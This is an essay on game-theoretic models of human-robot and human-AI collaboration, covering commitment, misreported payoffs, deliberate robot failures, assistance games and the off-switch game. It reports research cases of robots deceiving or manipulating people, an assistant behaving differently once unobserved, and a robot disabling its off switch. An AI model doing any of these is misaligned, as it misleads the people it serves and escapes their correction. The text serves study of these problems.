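In Muthukumar and Sahai's model, the follower is unsure what the leader's policy is but certain that the leader will stick to it. Economists usually explain such trust by reputation. A patient leader who meets a long series of short-lived followers has reason to act on its commitment every time, because later followers will have heard how it treated earlier ones. This explanation fails if the leader can tell whether others are still forming their opinion of it.

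*Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Brero and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in training leaders by reinforcement learning, where a program improves its policy by trial and error. Scoring a candidate policy requires knowing how followers would respond to it, so each training episode has two phases. In the response phase, a follower algorithm presents the leader with situations from the game, observes what the leader does in each, and works out its own policy, while the leader earns no reward. In the reward phase, the follower's policy stays fixed, the game restarts, and the leader's payoffs count.

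A leader that remembers the whole episode can tell the phases apart. In the two-by-two game, it could answer every query with row 2, so that the follower settles on column 2, and then play row 1. The leader would get 4, more than the 3.5 from its best commitment, and the follower would get nothing. Training would reward this policy because it earns the leader the most. But it is not a commitment, because the follower responded to a policy that the leader never played. A follower that knew the real policy would have picked column 1, and the leader would have got 2.

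Gerstgrasser and colleagues rule this out by restricting what the leader may remember. Its action can depend only on the game history it currently sees, and that history looks the same in a query as in real play, so the leader must use the same action probabilities in both. It can still use everything that has happened within the game, but not the fact that the follower queried it earlier. They prove that every possible commitment corresponds to exactly one policy of this restricted kind, with the same expected payoff. The best restricted policy is therefore also the best commitment against the given follower algorithm.

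The two phases also make training harder. Since queries earn no reward, a designer might save effort by updating the leader only on the reward phase. Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that such updates can, even on average, push the leader towards lower payoffs, because they ignore how the leader's answers to queries shaped the follower's behaviour. When they trained leaders with the full method in a trading task based on an Atari game, prices moved in favour of whichever party led, the seller or the buyer.

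This guarantee holds inside the simulator, where the designer controls what the leader can remember. Someone trying out a new assistant for a week is in the position of the follower algorithm, but the assistant need not behave the same way in the second week. It may have access to the date, or detect that she has stopped checking its work. She can use the trial to predict its later behaviour only if its policy doesn't depend on such cues, and she can't establish that by watching it.

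### Commitment as a visible act

One response is to stop assuming that people know the machine's policy. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) design a robot that tries to increase a person's power, measured roughly by how many different goals the person could attain, instead of trying to learn what the person wants. The person in their model cannot see the robot's plans. She can see which actions the robot has ruled out by committing itself, and she prepares for the worst of those that remain. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this pessimism to give the robot a reason to make commitments, not because it is realistic.

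In one example, a robot doesn't know whether a person wants task A or task B. The person's power depends on the sum of the squared probabilities of attaining each goal.

- The robot does A without asking. The person attains one goal for certain and the other never, and the sum is 1.
- The robot offers two unlabelled buttons and secretly plans to do A for one and B for the other. The person can only toss a coin, so each goal has a probability of one half and the sum is 1/2.
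- The robot labels the buttons and commits to the labels. The person presses the right one, and the sum is 2.

The robot reacts to the buttons in the same way whether or not it has labelled them, so the whole difference between 1/2 and 2 comes from the person knowing how it will react. Labelling is still better than doing A straight away as long as she presses the right button more than about 71% of the time.

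Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, keep the idea but drop the pessimism. The person adapts to what the robot has done in the past, and may believe anything about its future actions as long as she considers every action possible that it hasn't ruled out. They then state a proposition about commitment. It assumes that:

- there is one person, who is perfectly rational;
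- at the start, the robot can bind itself to any deterministic policy;
- the person's goals don't concern whether the robot commits;
- the robot always takes the action that is best by its measure of power.

According to the proposition, the robot's optimal choice under these conditions is to commit to the policy it would have followed anyway. The proof compares a game in which the robot has committed, so the person's beliefs about it are correct, with one in which it acts identically but has not committed, so her beliefs may be wrong. A rational person attains each goal at least as often when her beliefs are correct, so her power is at least as great.

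This shows that committing to that policy is no worse than not committing, so it is optimal for the robot to commit to something. But a different commitment can be better, as the buttons example shows. Suppose a person who sees no labels thinks A and B are equally likely after either button, and so tosses a coin. The uncommitted robot then does best to carry out A whatever she presses, because 1 is more than 1/2. Committing to that policy is worth 1, while committing to the labels is worth 2.

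Unlike von Stackelberg's leading firm, the robot has no reason to break its commitment, because once someone has pressed a labelled button, A and B are equally good by the robot's own measure. This makes its promise easier to believe than the limiter threat, which the assistant would rather not carry out.

Heitzig and Potham still assume that the commitment binds and that the person believes it, but they don't explain what would make it binding. They acknowledge that a robot usually can't describe a complicated policy in full, and suggest offering a few buttons, each labelled with a policy suited to a cluster of similar goals. Their 2025 simulation, in which a robot learned to fetch a key and unlock a door for a simulated person, tested the power measure but not the commitments. The measure also doesn't make the robot honest in general, and they expect that the robot might give people false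 beliefs about one another where this would help them coordinate.

### When the follower misleads the leader

The follower can also deceive the leader. A leader that tailors its commitment to the follower's payoffs has to find them out, and the follower may have reason to misreport them. In the two-by-two game, an honest follower faces the even mixture and gets 0.5. Suppose the follower claims that the bottom-left cell is worth 0.9 to it, when it is really worth nothing. The leader now believes that the follower will pick column 2 only if row 1 has a probability of at most 1/11. It commits to playing row 1 with probability 1/11, and the follower picks column 2, as its claim implies. The follower gets 0.91 instead of 0.5, and the leader gets 3.09 instead of 3.5.

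*Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) builds on a 2021 result by Birmpas and colleagues that a follower, by misreporting its payoffs, can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin value, the most the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. In the two-by-two game this value is 2, the same as the leader gets under simultaneous play, so the leader could lose everything it gained by committing. The follower in this game would not push the leader that low, because it can get close to its own maximum of 1 while the leader still gets about 3.

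The earlier work assumed that the follower knows the leader's payoffs. Chen and colleagues prove that the follower can find the best lie about its own payoffs without knowing the leader's. It reports a series of invented payoffs and observes how the leader commits in response to each. The number of reports and the computing time grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. The method requires the leader to treat each report as coming from a new follower, which is realistic on a website where one person can open many accounts, but less so for an assistant that has worked with the same person for years.

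The leader can't easily defend itself by watching for inconsistencies, because the follower keeps acting as if its report were true. Gan and colleagues showed in 2019 that finding the leader's best countermeasure is NP-hard. Chen and colleagues contrast their patient follower with a 2022 model by Haghtalab and colleagues, in which a leader more patient than the follower can learn from nearly truthful responses.

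None of this work is about assistance. Chen and colleagues' nearest example is an online platform that sets prices or recommendations from users' profiles. But the argument also applies to a person who exaggerates her needs to an assistant, if the assistant weighs those needs against something else. For example, a robot might divide its time among the residents of a care home, committing to the schedule that does the most good according to what they report. A resident who describes mild pain as severe then gets more visits, which take time away from residents who told the truth. To keep those visits, she has to go on behaving like someone in severe pain, so checking her reports against her behaviour won't reveal the lie.

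An assistant that serves one person and shares her goal gives her no such motive unless they disagree about the facts. For example, a driver who expects the assistant to turn on the limiter can claim to be in more of a hurry than she is, so that the assistant judges fast driving to be worth the risk and leaves the limiter off. She gains from the lie by her own estimate of the risk, but she loses if the assistant's estimate is right.

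The more closely an assistant adjusts its commitment to what people say, the more reason they have to exaggerate their needs. A coarser rule, such as a fixed minimum of visits for everyone and extra visits only after a nurse's assessment, gives people less to gain by exaggerating but is less responsive to real differences in need.

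## Assistants that know more than the person they help

The driver in the speed limiter example never changes her mind about the odds, so the assistant can only work around her mistake. But people who work alongside a robot change their minds when they see what happens after it tries something. A better-informed assistant can therefore choose actions that show them what it can and can't do, even if those actions give worse results at first.

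Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, turned this into a leader-follower game. The robot and the person receive the same payoff, and the robot knows what every pair of actions is worth. The person has her own picture of the payoffs, which may be wrong because she misjudges the robot's abilities. In each round the robot acts first, and she responds with whatever looks best to her. (In assistance games it is the other way round: the person knows the payoffs and the machine has to learn them.)

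The structure comes from repeated security games between a defender and an attacker. Designers of those games used expert knowledge to write down both sides' payoffs, and Nikolaidis and colleagues cite the success of this approach to justify a robot that knows the true payoffs. The assumption is arguably safer for robots, because an engineer can measure how much an arm can lift but nobody can measure what an attacker wants. Nikolaidis and colleagues changed two things. Their leader and follower want the same outcome, and the follower's picture of the payoffs changes as she learns. (How closely people in security-game experiments behave as the model predicts is a separate question.)

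### How the person learns

The payoffs form a matrix with a row for each robot action and a column for each human action. When the robot plays a row, the person learns with probability $\alpha$ what each of her possible responses to that action is worth, and otherwise learns nothing. She never forgets a row she has learned, and she learns nothing about rows the robot hasn't played. She doesn't consider why the robot chose the row or what it might do next.

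The model has three variants, which differ in when she learns and what the robot can see:

- She learns before she responds, for example because she sees the arm straining and works out the problem in time. The payoff in that round tells the robot whether she has learned.
- She learns from the outcome, after she has responded. The robot finds out before the next round, for instance by asking her.
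- She learns from the outcome, but the robot has to infer this from what she does in later rounds.

### The table-clearing game

A person and a robot arm clear a table together, and the payoff is the number of objects in the bins at the end of the round. The person can put two cups into a blue bin, and the robot can put two bottles into a red one. The person doesn't know that the robot can't detect a green bin in its way, so the robot may push the blue bin, with the cups in it, off the table when it reaches for a bottle. She also doesn't know that the robot can't lift the far bottle when full of water.

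| Robot's action | Person only clears the cups | She also moves a bin | She also moves a bin and empties the far bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up the near bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Try both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Nikolaidis and colleagues set $\alpha$ at 0.9 and the number of rounds at three, and assumed that the person learns nothing from an idle robot. At first the person only clears the cups, because she has seen no reason to do anything else.

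Suppose the robot tries both bottles in every round and can't see whether she has learned. The first attempt fails and earns 0. In the second round she has a 90% chance of emptying the bottle, so the expected payoff is 3.6. By the third she has had two chances to learn, so the probability rises to 99% and the expected payoff to 3.96.

| Robot's plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
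| Both bottles every time | 0 | 3.6 | 3.96 | 7.56 |
| Near bottle every time | 1 | 2.8 | 2.98 | 6.78 |
| Idle every time | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Near bottle first, then both | 1 | 0 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

Starting with the near bottle teaches her only to move the bin. When the robot tries both bottles in the second round, she hasn't seen it struggle with the far one, so she leaves the water in and the attempt fails.

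A robot that assumes complete learning makes this mistake. An earlier model by some of the same researchers treated people as adopting the robot's whole plan with some probability. In the table-clearing game, any attempt at a bottle would then teach her the entire matrix with probability 0.9. The robot therefore calculates an expected value of 1 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 8.56 for starting with the near bottle, which is more than 7.56. If she learns only what she saw, it gets 4.6, less than if it had done nothing.

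The early failure is worthwhile only if enough rounds remain to benefit from it. With two rounds, trying both bottles is worth 3.6, less than the 4 for staying idle. With three rounds, trying both bottles is the best plan as long as her chance of learning is above about 63%.

### Why planning is easier when the robot can see what she has learned

If the robot can't see whether she has learned, it has to track every row separately. Each row is new to her, possibly learned or certainly learned, so $m$ robot actions produce $3^m$ combinations. Three actions give 27 combinations, and 20 give about 3.5 billion. The general method's running time therefore grows exponentially with the number of actions.

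Nikolaidis and colleagues prove that the problem is much simpler when the robot can observe what the person has learned. Under the best policy, once the person has learned a row, the robot plays the best row they know until the end. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot settled on a familiar row and later switched to teach the person a better one. Teaching the better row one round earlier would have sacrificed no more reward and left an extra round to benefit from it, so the original policy was not the best one.

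The robot therefore only has to plan for the time before she has learned anything. Let $R_k$ be the highest payoff in row $k$ and $C_k$ the payoff from her untaught response to it. If she learns from outcomes, the value of having $n$ rounds left is

$$V_n = \max_k\ \big[\,C_k + \alpha\,(n-1)\,R_k + (1-\alpha)\,V_{n-1}\,\big], \qquad V_0 = 0.$$

The robot compares $m$ rows in each of $T$ rounds, so the computation grows only in proportion to $mT$. In the table-clearing game (with $\alpha$ set to zero for the idle row), the result is 7.6. The robot tries both bottles, continues if the person has learned, and otherwise stays idle for the last two rounds. Seeing what the person has learned adds only 0.04 to the result, but it makes the calculation far easier in larger games.

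### The experiment

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested these plans on a real robot with 60 people from a university campus. Each person played three rounds with one version of the robot, which assumed either partial or complete learning. In half of the conditions, the robot also received information about what the person had learned. After each round, the experimenter asked participants what they would do if the robot repeated its action, and typed "learned" or "not learned" into the program.

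Teams whose robot assumed partial learning earned 42% more when the robot couldn't see what people had learned and 52% more when it could. The learning assumption had a significant effect ($F(1,56)=18.58$, $p<0.001$), but whether the robot could see what people had learned did not, which fits the small gap between 7.6 and 7.56.

The individual predictions were less accurate. The model of partial learning implies an advantage of 64% (7.56 against 4.6) in the setting where the measured advantage was 42%. Some people did better than either model allowed, because they emptied the bottle before seeing the robot fail to lift it. Three of the eleven people whose robot tried both bottles from the start emptied it in the first round, explaining that there was enough time. Among those whose robot began with the near bottle, six out of ten left the water in the far bottle in the second round, though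 the robot's model assumed nine out of ten would empty it. In the group that saw the failed lift first, 73% responded correctly in round two, against the assumed 90%. With eleven people, a shortfall of that size could easily be chance, and everyone in the group had learned by round three. Even at 73%, trying both bottles would have been the best plan.

The experiment supports the narrow claim that a robot does badly if it expects people to learn things it hasn't shown them, but it doesn't establish that failing is a good way to teach. When the lift failed, the experimenter told participants that the motors had exceeded their limits and briefly explained how the strain on them depends on distance and force. No group was told about the full bottle in advance, the obvious alternative to letting the robot fail.

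Nikolaidis and colleagues chose $\alpha$ themselves, expecting most participants to learn, and say that other tasks and populations may need a different value. They also ran simulations with random payoffs and learning rates. Assuming partial learning worked better over a wide range of game lengths, though the advantage shrank in long games because all the simulated people eventually learned the true payoffs. But the simulated people were programmed to learn one row at a time, so the simulations measure how much the wrong assumption worsens results without testing whether real people learn this way.

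The robot also has to know what the person believes at the start. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, a summary of their research, that people vary widely and that a robot usually can't know in advance what a new partner is like. They present the same model as one in which the robot and the person maximise different rewards. As with the speed limiter, the mathematics is the same whether the person is mistaken or wants something else. This hardly matters for the far bottle, because the failed lift shows who was right.

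### Failing on purpose

Unlike the speed limiter's threat, which works best when it is never carried out, the failed lift has to happen to work. The robot accepts an avoidable payoff of 0, and the person ends up with a more accurate belief about the robot. Other researchers have gone further and considered robots that pretend to have limits.

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) studies a robot that clears a table while a person decides, object by object, whether to let it continue or step in. In one version, the robot breaks a wine glass in nine out of ten attempts to clear it. The payoff is −9 if the robot breaks the glass, 3 if it clears it, and 0 if the person takes it herself, so letting the robot try is worth −7.8 on average. The robot can't speak to warn her. It first tries to clear a can of fish, and if she lets it, it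 infers that she trusts it too much. It then deliberately fails with some water bottles so that she will step in when it reaches for the glass.

A successfully cleared bottle is worth 0.3 in this version, so the robot loses at most 0.9 by failing with all three. The failures are worthwhile if they make the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to take the glass. Chen and colleagues had reduced the value of a bottle from 1, and at the original value the failures would have had to raise that probability by 38 points. They tested the deliberate failures only in simulation, where the robot scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for one that tried to maximise trust. In their experiments with people, the robot always succeeded.

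In *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Zhang and Soh (2023) tested deliberate failure with 65 people, who watched videos of a robot passing kitchen utensils and chose whether to intervene. The robot could safely pass a spatula, a whisk and scissors but always dropped the knife. The first group saw it pass everything as well as it could. For the second group, a planner used a language model to predict people's reactions, and made the robot offer the scissors by the wrong end to those who had accepted the spatula and the whisk. In the second group, 28.1% let the robot pass the knife, compared with 63.6% in the first, and the average score was −1.88, compared with −4.24 ($p=0.042$). Of the 20 people who saw the deliberate failure, 18 took the knife themselves.

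The exceptions show how people generalise from what they see. Five people in the deliberate-failure group fetched the whisk themselves. The planner inferred that they already distrusted the robot and sent it straight to the knife, but they let the robot handle it because the knife's handle resembled that of the spatula, which the robot had handled successfully. Two others saw the robot fail with the scissors and still trusted it with the knife, because scissors are a different shape. In Nikolaidis and colleagues' model, a person learns only about the action she has seen. These people also drew conclusions about other actions, and a planner that ignores this can predict the opposite of their actual reactions.

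The fake failure also left people with a false belief, since the robot could in fact pass scissors. In a longer task, they might keep fetching the scissors themselves unnecessarily. A robot that always drops knives could say so or leave the knife alone, but the experiment offered neither option. Zhang and Soh suggest verbal communication as a topic for future work. Failing on purpose is easiest to defend when the failure shows a real limit and does little harm, and the robot can't just tell the person. The failed lift comes close to meeting these conditions, although someone could have told the person about the water.

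### What a failure costs in trust

The table-clearing experiment counted objects in bins and reported no trust ratings, but other studies have measured how trust changes after a failure. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), students' average trust in a delivery robot rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a success, then fell to 57.0, below where it started, after a scripted failure.

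It is less clear when a robot should fail. In the game, early failures are better because they leave more rounds to benefit from the lesson. Chen and colleagues' data suggest that early failures also reduce trust less, since trust fell further when it had been high. But they cite experiments by Desai and colleagues in which early failures reduced trust much more than later ones.

A failure may not damage trust for long. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), people watched videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, then bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. After a failure, later successes restored their confidence without any apology from the robot. A robot that fails once to make a point may therefore regain a person's trust, but she may also stop heeding the point. If she sees the robot fail with the scissors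 and then succeed ten times with other things, she may trust it with the knife again.

A robot can also admit its limits. *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (Shill, Hakim and Dey, 2024) reports a survey in which trust rose when robots acknowledged errors or limitations and fell when they failed often. Surveys are weaker evidence than bets or observed behaviour, but this result at least gives no reason to think that admitting errors or limitations reduces trust more than failing does.

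### Robots that hide what they can do

Sometimes a robot does best to reveal nothing about what it can do. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) studied teams with a common payoff in which the person doesn't know whether the robot is "capable" or "confused". Both players move simultaneously, so neither leads. In one example, the pair has five moves to reach either a near block worth 1 or a far block worth 2. A confused robot can only move towards the near block, and reaching the far one takes all five moves with both partners pulling towards it. A person who thinks there is only a 20% chance that the robot is capable, and who is slow to change her mind, won't start towards the far block. A capable robot couldn't convince her in time, so it does best to go for the near block, just as a confused robot would. In their simulations, hiding the robot's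 type was optimal more often when interactions were short or people learned slowly. Similarly, in the table-clearing game with two rounds, the robot does best to stay idle and teach nothing.

Sagheb and colleagues then compared such "opaque" robots with transparent ones in an online driving task with 30 people and a block-stacking task with 13. People scored higher with the opaque robots but had no clear preference. In the stacking task, they identified the robot's type 48% of the time when it was opaque, no better than guessing, and 75% when it was transparent. But the stacking task's scoring favoured predictability, because a robot that behaved the same way whatever its abilities was easier to match, and knowing those abilities helped little. Choosing the same block as the robot added 0.5 to the score and choosing a different one subtracted 0.5, while a taller block added only 0.1.

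Hiding an ability is more troubling when the robot and the person want different things. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) gives an example in which both want plates on the table, but each would rather the other carried them. If the person knows how little the robot minds carrying, it brings all four plates, and the payoffs are 2.4 for the robot and 4 for her. If she instead assumes that the robot isn't trying to mislead her, it can bring just one plate, so that she concludes carrying is hard for it and brings two herself. The robot then gets 2.8 and she gets 2. A person who allows for manipulation, and is already fairly sure that carrying is easy for the robot, isn't fooled.

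Losey and Sadigh also had ten people balance a simulated pendulum with a robot that sometimes unbalanced it at the start to make them do more. The participants did more, but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. They wrongly concluded that keeping it upright wasn't the robot's goal, yet felt they understood this robot about as well as one that always helped. Losey and Sadigh suggest using the method in rehabilitation, where patients may benefit from doing more themselves. A patient who has agreed to this resembles the driver who asks for the limiter. Without such an agreement, she can't tell whether the robot is failing for her benefit or to reduce its own effort.

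### Showing limits without failing

Recent research offers ways to correct people's beliefs about a robot without waiting for it to fail. People tend to assume that a robot sees as widely as a person does, so *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) tested visual markers of a robot's actual field of view with 41 people. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes a robot that stores the conditions for each of its actions in terms that map to English words, so it can explain a problem and work with the user to fix it. In the table-clearing game, such a robot could tell the person that it can lift the far bottle only when that bottle is empty. If she believed this, they could clear both bottles from the first round, for a total of 12 over three rounds instead of 7.56.

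*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes "capability onboarding", in which new users experience a robot's limits in structured sessions before using it unsupervised. It also calls for standard signals of what robots can and can't do, like traffic signals, so that people don't have to start over with each new robot. But a robot's abilities can change after the first session. Its software may improve while the user still believes what she learned at the start, or its hardware may wear out while months of uneventful use make her more confident. The table-clearing model assumes a fixed payoff matrix and a person who never forgets any of its rows, so it would treat her as fully informed in both cases.

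## People who know more than the assistant

A person can learn something about her robot from a failed lift, but she usually knows best what she wants. An assistant that doesn't know her goal has to learn it from what she does. How much it learns, and how much is lost in the process, depend on who acts first.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) set out the standard model, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ describing the person's goal. The person knows $\theta$ from the start, while the robot starts with only a prior (a probability for each value $\theta$ might take) and never observes the reward. At each step, both see the state of the world, choose their actions, and then see what the other did.

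The model grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers someone's reward function from their behaviour. This method has two weaknesses for building assistants. A robot that copies the reward function of someone making coffee will try to get coffee for itself, when it should help her get some. The method also assumes that she behaves as if nobody were watching, but a person who knows that a robot is learning from her has reason to act in ways that teach it.

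Finding the best pair of policies is extremely hard in general games with private information. In an assistance game, however, the only private information is $\theta$, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this reduces the problem to one with a single decision-maker who can't see the whole state. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible goals. There is always an optimal plan in which the robot acts only on the current state and its current belief about $\theta$, so it doesn't need to remember how it formed that belief.

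### Paperclips and staples

In one example, the person acts first and makes two items: two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot sees this and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to both of them, and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The robot initially treats every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

If the person considers only her own two items, she makes two staples when $\theta$ is below 1/2 and two paperclips when it is above. She might make one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 1/2. A robot that expects this infers from two staples that $\theta$ is between 0 and 1/2. It acts on the average of that range, 1/4, and makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each.

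| The person makes | The robot makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | $92(1-\theta)$ |
| One of each | 50 of each | $51$ |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | $92\theta$ |

If the person anticipates the robot's response, as a Stackelberg leader does, making one of each is better than making two staples when $51 > 92(1-\theta)$, or $\theta > 41/92$, and better than making two paperclips when $\theta < 51/92$. So she should make one of each when $\theta$ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. At $\theta = 0.49$, her own items are then worth 0.02 less than two staples would be, but the robot's output is worth 50 instead of 45.9.

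The robot's responses remain optimal after she changes her behaviour, so neither player would gain by deviating. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that an expert who simply does the task well may not be giving the best demonstration, even when the robot's responses are based on the assumption that she will act this way. They advise designers to expect experienced users to teach.

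They also tested this in simulation, with a robot that had to learn which parts of a grid were valuable. The expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. An instructive demonstration visited several good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot did better after the instructive demonstrations, whether it had 3 or 10 features to learn. It learned best when it expected the demonstrator to be fairly good but imperfect. The demonstrators were programs that were given the robot's learning method.

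This robot has to know what the leader's action means to work out its best response, whereas the follower in the earlier two-by-two game needed only to see the action. Suppose both players treated two staples as a request for paperclips, and two paperclips as a request for staples. Neither would gain by deviating, and the pair would earn an average of 68.3, compared with 69.3 under the natural code. But if each follows a different code, the robot makes 90 of the wrong item. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave this coordination problem open, and concede that nobody can program a person to follow an agreed policy.

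### Learning from the response to a commitment

The helper AI described earlier committed first and knew the goal. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021), the assistant still commits first but doesn't know the goal. In each episode it commits to a policy, the person observes the policy and responds, and the assistant observes the response. The assistant never sees the reward, though both players know how their actions change the world.

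In the main example, a person and an assistant move a cart through a seven-by-seven grid of locked doors. The assistant can unlock two doors at a time, and the person steers towards three rewards that only she can locate. The assistant commits to a policy for the doors, which in effect builds a maze, and her route through it gives the assistant information about where the rewards are.

Each response gives the assistant inequalities that the person's rewards must satisfy. Suppose a door to the north always opens and a door to the south opens half the time. If the person can try only one door and goes north, the northern room must be worth at least half as much to her as the southern one. The assistant can then rule out every reward function that violates this. It can't learn the scale of her rewards, or a constant added to all of them, from her choices, but neither affects which plan is best.

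Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that a single episode can be enough for the assistant to learn the person's reward function if it can create any environment it likes, an assumption they call very strong. The proof constructs an environment in which the person is exactly indifferent between two actions in every state but one. If she picks the same action everywhere, the inequalities rule out every reward function except her true one. If she breaks the ties differently, many others can remain possible. The assistant must also already know her reward function to build this environment, so the result is more useful for checking a guess about that function than for forming one.

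Their practical algorithm needs less power over the environment. It picks any reward function consistent with the responses so far, commits to the assistant's half of the best joint plan for that function, and adds the new inequalities. They prove that the average regret, the shortfall from the best commitment, eventually goes to zero. The proof assumes that the person responds optimally and breaks ties at random, and that her responses can contradict any guess that leads to a bad plan. They prove nothing about how many episodes this takes, but suggest that the number depends on how much the assistant can influence what happens.

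In simulations, regret fell substantially within a few episodes. An assistant that saw only the response to its first policy did much worse. When the simulated person made mistakes and the assistant saw only the path she took, it still learned more from watching her in new mazes than from watching her repeatedly in the same one. As in the helper-AI model, mistakes also mean there may be no single best commitment for every starting point.

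### When the expert hides the answer

*Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* shows that whether an assistant learns faster when it sees the reward as well as the person's response depends on what the person does. The leader in its model knows neither the goal nor how actions produce rewards. After each move, it sees a noisy reward and the response of a follower who knows everything and always does what is best in that round.

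In the worst case, the follower's skill prevents the leader from learning. Suppose the leader chooses a direction $a$ and the unknown best direction is $\theta$. The follower can let the choice stand, which is worth $\theta \cdot a$ (1 if the directions coincide, less the further apart they are), or take over and secure $1-\Delta$. The leader therefore always sees

$$\max\{\,1-\Delta,\ \theta\cdot a\,\}.$$

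Every choice that is not already close to the right direction earns the same reward and draws the same response. With $\Delta = 0.1$, about one direction in seven is close enough in two dimensions, about one in twenty in three dimensions, and fewer than one in ten thousand in ten dimensions.

*Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* calls this the "curse of expertise" and proves that no search strategy avoids it. For a problem with $d$ parameters, total regret over $T$ rounds grows at least as fast as $T^{(d-4)/(d-2)}$. Reducing average regret to $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $(1/\epsilon)^{(d-2)/2}$ rounds. For $d=20$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is a billion rounds, ignoring constant factors. If the follower let the leader control both actions, it would take about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ rounds, or 40,000. In the same way, an aggressive self-driving car never learns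 that its lane changes are dangerous if the other driver always swerves in time.

In other problems the response gives the answer away.

| What the follower's response reveals | Regret if the leader sees it | Regret if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The best action itself, which the leader can copy | about $\log^2 T$ | about $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Roughly where the best action lies | about $\sqrt{T}$ | at least $T^{(d-4)/(d-2)}$ |

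If there is no noise, a leader that can copy needs only one round.

Many learning algorithms are "optimistic", meaning that they try whichever action could still turn out to be the best. A leader that uses one can also miss an easy way to learn the goal. In one of the paper's examples, a neutral action is worth only 1/2, but the follower's response to it reveals the goal exactly. An optimistic algorithm never tries this action, because it can't be the best one, and so runs into the curse of expertise. To learn from it, the leader has to accept a poor round on purpose. The follower could also help by occasionally letting a bad action fail, but the model's follower considers only the current round. The paper leaves open how a more patient expert should behave.

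### The off-switch game

The assistant can also move first by proposing something and letting the person decide. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use this setup in *The Off-Switch Game* to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot has a plan worth $U$ to the person, who knows $U$. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off (worth 0), or wait for the person to either let the plan go ahead or switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) presents this as a game in which chance first draws $U$ from a distribution both players know, and only the person sees the result.

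Acting without asking is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$ to the robot, which has the same goal as the person. If she is rational, she allows the plan exactly when $U$ is positive, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. The incentive to wait is the difference between this and the better of the other two options:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\} = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)],\ \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\big\}.$$

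(This $\Delta$ is unrelated to the one in the previous example.) The robot's incentive is the average harm she prevents if it would otherwise have acted, or the average benefit she lets through if it would otherwise have stopped. The incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

Suppose a robot is deciding whether to throw out a stack of old papers. It assigns a 70% chance that this is worth 10 to the owner and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Throwing them out is worth 4 on average, and asking first is worth 7, so the incentive to wait is 3. If the owner's lost time and annoyance outweighed that 3, the robot would do better not to ask.

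Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$. Waiting is then worth $7 - 10e$, which is better than 4 only if $e$ is below 30%. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot should wait only if she is wrong less often than the robot would be. A robot that is 99% sure should ask only someone who errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

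They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she lets the plan go ahead, $\pi'$ is how steeply that probability rises as the plan gets better, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has a reason to leave the switch working only because her decision gives it information about the plan. If the switch were pressed at random, $\pi'$ would be zero and only the second term would remain, so the robot would have no such reason.

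A designer might therefore want to make the robot very unsure of itself, but such a robot is bad at choosing which plan to propose. In the simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and exaggerating the uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more plans to choose from. The model makes the person the only source of information about $U$. The paper acknowledges that a robot with another source might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and decide for itself.

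### When the robot has private information too

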